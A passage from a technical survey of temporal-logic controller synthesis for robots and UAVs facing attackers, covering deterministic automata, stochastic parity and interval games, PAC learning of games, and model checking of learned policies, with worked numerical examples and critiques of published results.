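Other formulas need more complex conditions. In *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025), a Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (L, K), where L and K are sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. The patrol needs only one pair, with "bad" in L and "round done" in K. A parity automaton gives each state a number, called its priority, and accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The patrol needs priority 0 for "round done" and 1 for all other states.

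The set L matters for rules such as F G home, which requires the UAV to eventually stay at home forever. The automaton has two states, "home" and "away", and a single pair with "away" in L and "home" in K. The UAV may leave home any finite number of times.

The same rule shows why the automaton has to be deterministic in a game. A nondeterministic automaton for F G home can wait, guess at some step that the UAV will never leave home again, and reject if the guess turns out wrong. This works when the whole run is already fixed, because some correct guess exists whenever the rule holds. Suppose the attacker can blow the UAV out of its home area exactly once. The UAV can return and stay forever, so the value of the rule is 1. But if the controller has to make the guess during the game, the attacker can wait for the guess and then use its one gust. The product game then has value 0, an error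 that a deterministic automaton avoids because it makes no guesses.

In the worst case, deterministic automata for LTL are much larger than nondeterministic ones. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) translates LTL into nondeterministic automata of exponential size and deterministic Rabin automata of doubly exponential size, and both sizes are asymptotically optimal. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) cites a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(n)) states for a formula of length n. The number of Rabin pairs can grow too, although the translation in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) needs at most 2^n of them. Deterministic parity automata are also doubly exponential in the worst case, and *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) removes a redundancy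 from its translation to avoid a third exponential. Typical patrols need far fewer states than these bounds. The automaton for a patrol of m places, built like the one above, has m + 2 states.

### Finding where the patrol can continue for ever

The checker forms the product of the game and the automaton, then looks for a region where the controller can stay and keep succeeding. Niu and Clark's first paper gives the procedure for G F goal ∧ G ¬unsafe. In the patrol's product game, "round done" replaces the goal and "bad" replaces the unsafe states.

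1. Remove every controller action that could lead to an unsafe state, with any positive probability, for some action of the attacker. A state with no actions left counts as unsafe too. Repeat until nothing changes.
2. Among the remaining states, keep those from which the controller has a positive chance of reaching a goal state whatever the attacker does.
3. Count all the others as unsafe, including any goal states among them, and go back to step 1. Stop when nothing more drops out.

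In the remaining region, the controller plays every remaining action with positive probability. None of these actions can lead out of the region, and from each state the UAV has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. It therefore reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

For states outside the region, the checker only has to compute how likely the controller is to reach it. It does this by value iteration, solving a matrix game in every state, as for the two robots. Niu and Clark prove that, among strategies that depend only on the current state, the highest guaranteed probability of reaching the region equals the highest guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula.

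Suppose the UAV has to fly through a gap with a mast in the middle. The controller steers left or right of the mast while the attacker pushes left or right. If both pick the same side, the UAV hits an obstacle with probability 0.4, and otherwise it gets through. If the controller picks a side by tossing a fair coin, the UAV gets through with probability 0.8 whatever the attacker does. Suppose also that all three places lie beyond the gap, in open air where the attacker can't cause a crash. Then the good region is everything beyond the gap, and the value of the whole patrol formula from the near side is 0.8.

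Niu and Clark tried the procedure on a robot in a square of 25 regions, two of them unsafe, with the goal in one corner. The probability of success was 1 only when the robot started in the goal region. They compared the robot's strategy with one computed as if no attacker existed, and let the attacker respond as harmfully as possible to each. The strategy that allowed for the attacker had the higher probability of success from every starting region. In *Optimal Secure Control*, they made the same comparison for a UAV with a delivery task, and they report a probability of 0.6684 for the strategy that allowed for the attacker and 0.3619 for the one that did not. These figures don't measure how much performance is lost by allowing for an attacker when nobody attacks.

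They also depend on estimated transition probabilities. In the 25-region example, the method samples random positions within each region, random inputs and random disturbances, and counts where the robot ends up. The good region depends on which transitions are impossible, and sampling can't distinguish an impossible transition from a rare one. If some pair of inputs leads to an unsafe region with probability 0.001, there is a 0.37 probability that none of 1,000 samples will end there. The checker might then report a probability of 1 for a patrol that is bound to end in a crash.

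Restricting the courier to strategies without memory can distort the answer in the other direction. Suppose the courier robot that has to get past a guard at a gate now faces an endless series of such gates. If it runs with the same positive probability at every step, a guard that closes every gate eventually catches it. If it never runs, the guard can leave the first gate open for ever and the courier never gets through. So every strategy without memory guarantees only probability 0. But a courier that counts gates can run with probability 0.005 at the first gate and halve that probability at each later one. Its total risk is then at most 0.01, so it gets through all the gates with probability at least 0.99. A value computed for memoryless strategies is still a valid guarantee, but it may be far lower than what a strategy with memory can achieve.

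### Parity games and reachability

When an automaton has several Rabin pairs, looking for a good region for each pair separately can give the wrong answer. For example, the rule G F tower ∨ F G ¬tower requires that the UAV either pass the tower again and again or, from some point on, never pass it. Every run satisfies this rule. But if the attacker decides at each step whether the UAV passes the tower, the controller can't guarantee either half, so a check of one pair at a time finds no good region and returns 0 instead of 1. This problem doesn't arise in a Markov decision process, where no opponent can keep switching between the pairs.

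A parity condition treats all the cases together. If states at the tower have priority 0 and all others have priority 2, every run is accepted. The checker then has to solve a stochastic parity game. For turn-based games, researchers already knew how to turn this into a question about reaching a target, but only through a chain of intermediate games. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, found a direct way. (A simple stochastic game is a turn-based game in which one player wants to reach a target and the other wants to prevent it.)

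The reduction adds a tiny chance that the game ends each time it enters a state. The game ends in a win if the state's priority is even and in a loss if it is odd. The chance of ending is far larger for lower priorities, so if the same states keep recurring, the game will most probably end at a state with the lowest recurring priority. That priority also decides the parity game.

The chances have to be extremely small to leave the best strategies unchanged. For a game with ten states and probabilities in tenths, the largest is about 10^(−224) by the bound in the proof, and each further priority shrinks the chance by a similar factor. Berthon and colleagues think the reduction is unlikely to be very efficient in practice. But these numbers need only polynomially many digits, so the reduction runs in polynomial time. It confirms directly that turn-based stochastic parity games are in NP ∩ co-NP,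 like reachability games, and it lets any efficient solver for reachability games handle parity games too. The reduction doesn't cover Niu and Clark's games, which are concurrent, and the product game with the automaton may already be enormous.

### When every round carries a risk

Now suppose that place 3 is on the near side of the gap and the other two places are beyond it, so the UAV has to cross the gap twice in every round. The good region is then empty, and the value of the whole formula is 0. With the coin toss, the UAV survives ten crossings with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. Always steering left is worse, because the attacker can match it every time and cause a crash with probability 0.4 per crossing. But that strategy also satisfies the formula with probability 0, so the checker does not rank the coin toss above it.

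Niu and Clark's second method is for rules that combine a task with a condition that should hold at every step, such as G ¬obstacle. Among the strategies that make the task as likely as possible, it searches for one that minimizes violations of the condition, measured here as an average per round of the patrol. Each violation now adds a penalty instead of sending the automaton into a permanent "bad" state, so the patrol continues. If the UAV in the gap survives each contact with an obstacle and still gets through, the coin toss results in 0.4 violations per round, and always steering left results in 0.8.

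In Niu and Clark's case study of a UAV patrol, each violation of the safety rule added 20 to the cost. The strategy that took the attacker into account had an average cost of 23.90, compared with 40.52 for the one that ignored it. Niu and Clark give the improvement as 28.67%, but their two costs imply 41%. Even the better strategy violated the rule about 1.2 times per round on average, compared with 2.0 for the other.

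The probability of satisfying the whole formula doesn't measure when or how often the UAV fails. A crash in the first round counts the same as one in the thousandth, and after the first violation, further ones carry no penalty. The average number of violations per round does distinguish these cases, but it assumes that the UAV can continue after hitting an obstacle. This objective also gives the patrol absolute priority, so the controller will allow any number of violations if it can't otherwise keep patrolling. Because the average is taken over the long run, a UAV that hits a hundred obstacles before settling into a safe route has an average of 0.

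For a small UAV that brushes against foliage, the average may be the better measure. If an obstacle could be a person, it makes more sense to maximize the probability of no violation during a mission, even if the robot patrols less effectively.

A designer can also explicitly rank the tasks by importance, as in *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018). If the attacker makes it impossible to satisfy them all, the controller satisfies the most important ones and violates the others. Niu, Fu and Clark formulate this as a nonlinear optimization problem and use a heuristic to solve it faster.

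Another option is to require some goals with certainty and others only with a non-zero probability. For example, the UAV might have to avoid collisions with probability 1 and have some chance of reaching a distant charging point. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies such combinations in turn-based games, where each goal is to reach a set of states or never leave one. If the designer wants all the goals at once, one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Finding out which player has it is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. If the rule uses both "and" and "or", and includes both certain and merely possible goals, in some games neither player has a winning strategy. Requiring only a non-zero probability is also a weak guarantee, since one in a billion would satisfy it.

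### A UAV that cannot trust its position signal

So far, the controller has always known the true state of the game, but an attacker can hide it by faking the GPS signal. In *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019) consider a UAV on a grid that an attacker can divert slightly at every step. If the UAV heads north, it may really move north, north-east or north-west, while its GPS shows north. Larger errors would reveal the attack. From time to time, a human operator can try to work out the true position from the UAV's camera images. The chance of success depends on the UAV's true position and its estimated position.

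A model checker such as PRISM-games assumes that all players see the whole state. Given this model as it stands, it could compute a strategy that steers by the true position, which the real UAV doesn't know. Elfar and colleagues solve the problem by changing the order of the moves:

1. The UAV makes several moves in a row. The model updates the position where the UAV believes it is and stores the moves in a list.
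2. The UAV asks for a position check.
3. The attacker now makes its postponed moves, one for each move on the list and within the limits that this move sets.
4. Chance decides whether the check succeeds. If it does, the UAV learns its true position and the model clears the list. If it fails, the model discards the attacker's moves, and the UAV continues with the list intact.

The UAV chooses its moves before the attacker acts, so its strategy can't depend on what the attacker does next. This order works because the UAV learns nothing about the attack between checks. The result is an ordinary turn-based game with full information.

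Safety depends on the UAV's true position throughout its route, and its position at the time of the check doesn't show whether it crossed a hazard zone on the way. To find where the UAV could have been, the checker can explore "what if" branches in which the attacker makes its postponed moves after each stored move.

Each successful check starts a new, smaller game from a known position. For each of these, Elfar and colleagues ask PRISM-games for

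⟨⟨uav⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U≤k (locate ∧ reach) ]

which is the highest probability of a successful position check at an acceptable point within k steps, with no hazard before then. They then join the small games into a Markov decision process in which only the attacker still has choices, and compute how likely the UAV is to reach its final target.

With at most three position checks, this probability lies between 33.7%, if the attacker does as much harm as it can, and 94.4%, if its choices happen to suit the UAV best. Only the lower figure is guaranteed, and with fewer than three checks the guaranteed probability is 0. The 33.7% guarantee applies to the particular strategy that Elfar and colleagues assembled. They optimized each small game for a safe position check, so a strategy optimized for the whole mission might guarantee more.

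The timing of the checks matters too. If the attacker can strike only after the second step, a check is most likely to succeed at step 4. If it can strike after the first step, the best time is step 3, and by step 6 no flight plan avoids the hazards. The model allows no attack on the first step, because otherwise the UAV could circle its target indefinitely.

The list of stored moves makes the game grow quickly. On an 8 × 8 map with attacks possible after the first step, one of the small games has 11,608 states if the UAV can make four moves between checks and 876,550 if it can make seven. Building the larger game took almost four minutes, but the query took only six seconds. The joined model has 6,212 states, so splitting the mission at successful checks helps a great deal.

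Postponing the attacker's moves also gives it an unrealistic advantage. It responds to the UAV's first move only after the UAV has made all its other moves up to the check, so it can plan knowing the entire route. The guarantee still holds against a real attacker, who knows less, but it may be too low. Elfar and colleagues warn that this caution can easily leave no acceptable strategy.

Their method also assumes that the UAV learns everything when it checks and nothing at other steps. A controller that gets partial information at every step, such as a noisy camera image, needs a different approach. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (2021) uses controllers with a fixed number of memory states for such cases, and adds memory states to raise the probability of satisfying the formula.

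## Robots whose transition probabilities are uncertain

In the worked example, the drone's failure rate was exactly 0.1. Engineers would estimate a real drone's rate from tests, and might know only that it lies between 0.09 and 0.11. If the failure rate is p, a drone that starts at distance 2 stays safe for ten steps with probability (1 − p)⁹ under reading A (no collision and no loss of view) and (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ under reading B (no collision).

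| Failure rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.775 |
| 0.10 | 0.387 | 0.736 |
| 0.11 | 0.350 | 0.697 |

The drone can guarantee only the values in the last row. Under A, the uncertainty reduces the guaranteed probability by about a tenth over ten steps and by about a fifth over twenty, from 0.135 to 0.109.

The lowest failure rate can be the worst one. If someone who means A installs the strategy computed for B, a retreating vehicle at distance 2 stays in view after the first step only if the move fails, so the worst failure rate there is the lowest, 0.09. In a model with thousands of uncertain probabilities, nobody can tell by inspection which end of each interval is worse, so the checker has to compute it.

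### Nature as an extra opponent

He and Parker, whose equilibrium figures for the two robots on a grid came up earlier, wrote their study mainly about this problem. In their interval games, each transition has a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact probability. An extra player, called nature, picks the actual probabilities within these limits. If robot 1 wants to maximize its probability of success, nature sides with robot 2. The checker updates each state in three stages:

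1. For every pair of moves, find the probabilities within the intervals that give the lowest expected value at the next step.
2. Enter these expected values in the matrix game for the state.
3. Solve the matrix game by linear programming and store the result as the state's new value.

The first stage has a simple greedy solution. Suppose a robot normally reaches the cell it aims for with probability 0.75 and slips to either side with probability 0.125, and each figure may be off by 0.01. The values of the three cells come from the previous update:

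| Cell | Value | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.9 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.115 to 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.115 to 0.135 | 0.135 |

Nature starts with all three lower limits, which add up to 0.97, and has 0.03 left to distribute. The right-hand cell has the lowest value, so it gets another 0.02, the most its interval allows. The remaining 0.01 goes to the left-hand cell, which has the next lowest value. The expected value is then 0.768, compared with 0.775 for the exact probabilities. No other choice gives a lower value, because that would require moving probability from a better cell to a worse one, and the limits don't allow it.

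The other two stages are the same as for exact probabilities. In the corridor, two robots on the same side avoided a collision with probability 0.2. If this probability could range from 0.15 to 0.25, nature would choose 0.15 for both "left, left" and "right, right". Robot 1 would still toss a fair coin, but its guarantee would drop from 0.6 to 0.575.

The method handles the probability of reaching a target and expected rewards, over a finite or infinite horizon, but not every LTL formula. It can handle a safety rule if the rule's monitor runs alongside the model, because checking the rule then means computing the probability of reaching the monitor's "bad" state. The monitor is deterministic, so it adds no uncertainty.

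### Why it doesn't matter when nature chooses

Nature could fix all its probabilities before the robots choose their strategies, or it could wait until it has seen their moves. Waiting looks more dangerous for robot 1, but the value is the same:

max over σ₁ ( min over σ₂ and P ) = min over P ( max over σ₁ ( min over σ₂ ) )

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the robots' strategies, P is nature's choice of probabilities, and both sides refer to robot 1's probability of success.

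Each pair of moves in each state has its own probability intervals, so nature can fix its choice for every pair in advance without doing any worse. In the corridor, for example, the worst probability for "left, left" is 0.15, however often the robots choose that pair.

He and Parker prove the general result by building an ordinary concurrent game. After the robots move, this game enters an intermediate state that records both moves. Robot 2 and nature act as a single player, who in that state picks one of the finitely many extreme distributions that the intervals allow. This finite two-player game is determined, so either player can commit first without changing the value. The checker does not have to build the larger game. It solves nature's problem once for each pair of moves, whereas the other order would seem to require a separate solution for every randomised strategy.

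### What a margin of 0.01 costs

He and Parker added this method to PRISM-games and reran existing benchmarks, with a margin of 0.01 around every uncertain probability in the robot model. Robot 1 again tries to reach the opposite corner without crashing into a hostile robot 2, with a deadline equal to the grid's side length.

| Side of the grid | Value, exact | Value, ±0.01 | Time, exact | Time, ±0.01 |
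|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 s | 0.97 s |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.9 s | 7.2 s |

The loss grows with the size of the grid because the robot makes more moves, and nature can make each of them slightly worse. On the largest grid, the same small margin lowers the guaranteed probability by almost a fifth.

In the paper's main comparison of games between opponents, using intervals instead of exact transition probabilities at most doubled the computing time. A model with more than two million states was slightly faster with intervals, taking about 4,260 seconds instead of 4,670, because its values converged after fewer updates.

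One query computes the lowest expected cost at which robot 1 can reach its goal. Adding the intervals lowered this cost from 4.55 to 4.39 on the grid of side 4, and lowered it on the larger grids too, although a hostile nature should raise it. This is probably because the theory sets nature against whichever player maximizes. In a "min" query that player is robot 2, so nature helps robot 1. An engineer who computes the lowest probability of a collision should therefore check which player nature opposes before treating the result as a guarantee.

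### Equilibria that hold for every probability

If each robot has its own goal, nature has no obvious objective when it chooses the transition probabilities. In the approach of He and Parker, nature minimizes the sum of the two robots' results. The robots' strategies must also form a robust equilibrium, in which neither robot gains by deviating, whichever probabilities within the intervals are the true ones.

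A robust equilibrium, in which each robot's strategy is a best response to the other's whatever the exact probabilities are, may not exist. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, and each opens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the exact probabilities were known, the robot would have a best choice. But the first door is better for some probabilities and the second for others, so no choice, not even a coin toss, is best for all of them, and there is no robust equilibrium. The robot can still guarantee at least a 0.4 probability of getting through by picking either door. In the grid benchmark, the tool also found no robust equilibrium when the two robots minimized their expected costs.

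Confirming a robust equilibrium requires checking all the allowed probabilities, not just one set. In a small game from the paper, each player chooses A or B. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2p and player 2 gets 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.4. Nature minimizes the sum, 1 + p, by choosing p = 0.2, which gives player 2 a payoff of 0.8. Player 2 would get only 0.7 by switching to A, so "both choose B" looks stable. But at p = 0.4, player 2 gets only 0.6 and would gain by switching. For each candidate equilibrium, the tool therefore computes the most that each player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and discards the candidate if that gain exceeds the tolerance.

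These extra checks are expensive. With the same grids and deadlines as before, the equilibrium query gave these results:

| Side of the grid | Sum of both probabilities, exact | Sum, ±0.01 | Time, exact | Time, ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.0 s | 55 s |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s |

On the grid of side 12, the margin of 0.01 makes the computation more than 300 times as long.

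The exact figures in this table don't fit those for the hostile game. Half of each sum should be an upper bound on what one robot can guarantee, but on the smallest grid this bound is 0.78 and the reported guarantee is 0.81. The gap is wider on the larger grids. The two sets of runs probably used different settings, such as a different chance of slipping, or one of them contains an error. This mismatch doesn't change the effect of the margin within each table.

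### Where the intervals come from

The most direct way to get an interval for a transition probability is to run tests. If a drone fails 350 times in 3,500 test moves, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.11. If the true rate lies in that interval, the drone can stay safe under A with probability at least 0.350. The guarantee depends on that condition, and intervals computed this way contain the true rate 95% of the time.

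The more transition probabilities a model has, the more confident the engineer must be in each interval. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true value, about 50 of them will probably miss it. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the engineer can allow each one an error probability of only 0.00005, which requires wider intervals or more tests. The tests also have to match the conditions of use, because an interval estimated indoors may not hold in wind.

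Intervals can also express disagreement between sources. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weather centres that publish different probabilities of rain for the same place and time.

### What separate intervals cannot express

Since nature chooses separately for each state and each pair of moves, it can combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose a robot has to take one of two lanes, exactly one of which is icy. It gets through the icy lane with probability 0.1 and the dry lane with probability 0.9. If it tosses a coin to pick a lane, it gets through with probability 0.5, whichever lane is icy. An interval model gives each lane a range from 0.1 to 0.9, so nature can make both lanes icy, and the guaranteed probability drops to 0.1.

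In the true version of this example, the order of choice would matter. If nature had to choose the icy lane first and the robot knew the choice, the robot would get through with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The two orders give the same probability in the interval model only because that model treats the lanes as independent.

The drone also has a single failure rate, while an interval model allows a different rate for each distance, each pair of moves and each number of steps left. This extra freedom happens not to make the worst case any worse under A and B, because a higher rate never helps the drone against the best strategies.

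Berthon and colleagues allow probabilities to depend on shared parameters. In the lane example, the chance of getting through would be x on the left and 1 − x on the right, with x between 0.1 and 0.9, and a coin toss would again guarantee 0.5. They study how hard it is to verify a coalition's strategy under three kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Does a reachability requirement hold for every allowed probability? | Does a coalition with limited memory have a strategy that works for every allowed probability? |
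|---|---|---|
| Each probability may be off by at most ε | polynomial time | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Any number of shared parameters | universal theory of the real numbers | third level of a similar hierarchy over the real numbers |

A problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is to decide whether some short object, here a strategy, passes a quick test against every short challenge. Deciding the universal theory of the real numbers means determining whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real values of its variables. These complexity results are upper bounds, and for most of them nobody has proved that the problems are that hard.

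The players in this study may also see only part of the state, like the UAV that couldn't trust its position signal. If such players can remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in general what a coalition can achieve, even in a system without chance. Berthon and colleagues therefore limit each strategy to an automaton with a fixed number of memory states. This is more flexible than remembering only the last few observations, because the automaton can store one important event as long as necessary. They contribute theory rather than a tool, and they describe related single-agent techniques as not yet ready for systems with several agents.

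Interval games also require the modeller to know whether each transition is possible, and to give every possible transition a lower limit above 0. For the drone without a horizon, the value of A is 0 at any positive failure rate but 1 at a rate of exactly 0, and test data can't show which case applies. With a horizon of ten steps, this distinction matters little because the value changes only slightly between a rate of 0 and a tiny positive one.

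### Learning a game with a known margin of error

Instead of measuring the probabilities first and checking the model afterwards, an algorithm can do both in a loop and decide for itself when it has enough data. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, present such an algorithm for two players. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user sets a tolerance ε and a permitted error probability δ, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

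1. Estimate the transition probabilities for each state and pair of moves from the runs so far, and surround each estimate with a confidence region that shrinks as data comes in.
2. If all the regions are small enough, solve the game robustly over them and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute a joint strategy that is as likely as possible, in the worst case, to reach a combination with too little data. Follow it for a batch of runs and return to step 1.

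The algorithm measures the size of a region by the L¹ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A drone whose failure rate is off by 0.01 has an L¹ error of 0.02, because its success rate is off by the same amount. The algorithm stops when

½ · R · H² · (largest possible L¹ error) ≤ ε/4

where R is the largest reward per step and H is the horizon. The horizon appears squared because errors accumulate. After h steps, the predicted distribution over states may be off by up to h times the error of a single step, and adding this up over H steps gives about H²/2.

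With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then returns either a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, or a correct report that the game has no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies. If such an equilibrium exists, the sum of the players' results under the returned strategies is also within ε of the sum under the best one. The algorithm doesn't detect every game that lacks such an equilibrium.

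The number of runs it needs is at most of the order of

R² · H⁴ · |S|² · |A| / (p · ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of joint moves, and p measures how easily the players can reach the least accessible combination. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 16, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4. In experiments with small games of up to 60 states, He and Parker found that the number of runs grew with roughly the power 3.9 of the horizon and 2.1 of 1/ε, close to the theory. The growth with the number of states was milder, with a power of 1.4 instead of 2.

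For the drone with a horizon of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stopping rule requires an L¹ error of at most 0.0005, so the algorithm must estimate the failure rate to within 0.00025. By the formula for the confidence regions, this takes about 400 million tries for each combination of distance and moves. By contrast, 3,500 ordinary tests were enough to place the drone's guaranteed probability under A between 0.350 and 0.428.

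Part of the difference arises because the tester knows that a single failure rate applies everywhere, while the algorithm estimates every combination separately. Most of it comes from the stopping rule, which has to be safe for any game with that horizon. An engineer who needs only one value can instead solve the interval game twice, once with the least favourable transition probabilities the intervals allow and once with the most favourable, and collect more data until the two results are close.

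The games in the experiments needed millions of runs even with a tolerance of 0.2:

| Game | Runs with targeted exploration | Runs with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between a safe and a risky action | 5.9 million | 11.6 million |
| Two vehicles merging in traffic | 6.9 million | 7.0 million |
| Players with cyclic preferences | 18.4 million | 46.8 million |
| Coordination with a delayed reward | 43 million | 730 million |

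Targeted exploration matters most in the last game, where random moves rarely reach the important states.

In separate tests with a tolerance of 0.1, the learned strategies did as well as those computed from the true probabilities whenever an exact equilibrium existed. The game with cyclic preferences has no exact equilibrium, and the algorithm reported this in all ten runs. In another game, as in the game of the courier at the gate, a player has near-optimal strategies but no optimal one. The algorithm returned a strategy of hiding with probability 0.999 at each step, which is a correct approximate answer, although it could also have reported that no exact equilibrium exists.

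The guarantee assumes that the algorithm is given all the states, the rewards and the possible transitions. It also assumes that the algorithm controls both players while it explores, so the algorithm can't learn this way from a real attacker who chooses its own moves. Finally, the algorithm has to try every relevant combination many times, including those that end in a crash. This is realistic only in a simulator, so the guarantee applies to the simulator.

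### Learning without a model

A robot can also learn a strategy for an LTL formula without estimating any transition probabilities. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues do this for turn-based games between a controller and an adversary in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021). Their method runs the unknown game alongside a parity automaton for the formula. They call the automaton's priorities colours and reverse the convention above, so a run satisfies the formula if the largest colour that recurs forever is odd.

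Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, so the method derives them from the colours. If the automaton has κ colours, the method assigns each state with colour c the number r = ε^(κ − c), where ε is now a small parameter. The state gives a reward of r if c is odd and 0 if c is even, and it multiplies all later rewards by 1 − r.

This has the same effect as ending the game with probability r at each visit, with a payoff of 1 if it ends on an odd colour. The reduction from parity games to reachability games uses the same idea.

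For the UAV that patrols three places, two colours are enough: 1 for "round done" and 0 for everything else. Suppose a round takes ten steps. One UAV never crashes, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Another crashes with probability 0.01 in every round. It will crash eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Starting from "round done", their expected total rewards are:

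| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Probability of satisfying the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crashes | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Crashes in 1% of rounds | 0.481 | 0.091 | 0 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of deterministic, memoryless strategies in the product game, the expected total reward approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as ε approaches 0. For a fixed ε, the reward and the probability can differ widely, and the learner may choose the wrong strategy. Suppose the UAV can choose between the risky patrol in the table and a detour that ends in disaster with probability 0.6 but otherwise leads to a risk-free patrol. The detour satisfies the formula with probability 0.4. At ε = 0.01, its expected reward is about 0.37, which is lower than the risky patrol's, so the learner would choose the risky patrol even though it satisfies the formula with probability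 0. At ε = 0.001, the learner would choose the detour.

A smaller ε slows learning. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, a state of colour 0 multiplies later rewards by 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, so its effect takes extremely long to learn. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start with a single colour and add more only when the task requires them.

A standard algorithm such as minimax-Q can then learn from these rewards. It stores an estimate for each state and action, corrects the estimate after every observed step, and assumes that the adversary will choose the worst action for the controller. The resulting strategy can be unusual. In one example, a robot must eventually stay at its charger forever. One route always gets it there, but the adversary can then repeatedly carry it away. On the other route, the robot has a 0.1 chance of getting permanently stuck at the charger. The robot should take the second route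 because getting stuck is the best outcome available.

The method guarantees that its estimates approach the right values for a given ε if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and adjusts the estimates at a suitable rate. Those values approach the true probabilities only as ε shrinks. Training stops after finitely many steps at some positive ε, and the method provides no bound on the remaining error. The training data may also include no example of a rare crash, just as sampling could miss a rare transition in the patrol under attack. The PAC algorithm handles this case better, partly because its input specifies that the crash is possible.

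## Learned team policies checked after training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers that turns an agent's observation into an action. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether, for example, one drone will ever hit another. But the network stops changing once training ends, so a model checker can treat it like any other fixed strategy.

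### Which choices remain

If every agent follows a fixed policy, the game becomes a Markov chain. If only one team does, the game becomes a Markov decision process when the other agents act as a single opponent, or a smaller game when they have different aims.

Suppose training has given the drone its best policy for reading A (no collision and no loss of view), which is to back off at distance 1, stay in place at 2 and move closer at 3. Training has also given the vehicle a policy, which is to retreat at distance 1 and approach at distances 2 and 3. Starting from distance 2, the two stay between distances 1 and 3 forever, even when the drone's moves fail, so the checker returns a probability of 1. With the same drone and a free vehicle, the probability is still 0.387 over ten steps and 0 without a horizon, as before. Both results are correct, but the first covers only this vehicle policy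 and may no longer hold after further training.

### Building only the states that the policies reach

With fixed policies, the checker doesn't need the whole game. It can build the Markov chain step by step:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the agents' networks on this state to get their actions.
3. Add only the states to which these actions can lead, with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new ones appear.

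*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this to games in which the agents take turns. A variable in the model records whose turn it is, and a small program passes each state to that agent's network. Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM, then checks the finished chain. The properties are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal formulas as rPATL does, but without coalitions.

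| Game | Question | Probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid | Do two of them ever collide? | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Two fighters with 5 hit points each | Does fighter 1 win? | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Two fighters with 20 hit points each | Does fighter 1 use its healing item? | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| 100 agents choose between two gambles | Does agent 1 ever lose? | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

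The full model of the fight with 20 hit points has more than 31 million states, and Storm ran out of memory on it. In the gambling game, the full model was too large with 24 agents. For a complete fight, which starts at 100 hit points, the full model exceeded the memory, and the step-by-step construction hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The full model, though, gives the best or worst result that any policies could achieve, while the small chain evaluates only one set of policies. The chain for the 100 gamblers is small because each gambler always makes the same choice, which leaves little more than a list of turns. The collision probability of 0.36 isn't typical of learned policies, since Gross was measuring the checker's speed and didn't try to train good agents.

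The method also replaces a randomised policy with its most likely action. In the corridor game, this would make the result badly wrong. If each robot goes left with probability 0.51, they avoid a collision with probability about 0.6. The shortcut sends both left every time, so the checker would give this probability as 0.2.

Fixed policies don't protect against a badly written formula. Gross reports that an agent playing noughts and crosses fills three cells in a particular order with probability 1. The formula has this form, where x, y and z are the three cells:

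((x empty U x marked) U y marked) U z marked

Suppose the agent marks the cells in reverse order (z, y, x). Cell x is empty until the agent marks it, so the innermost part is true from the start. The agent marks y at some point, so the middle part is also true, and the same goes for z. The formula therefore holds for any order, and the probability of 1 shows only that the agent eventually marks all three cells.

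### Turning networks into decision trees

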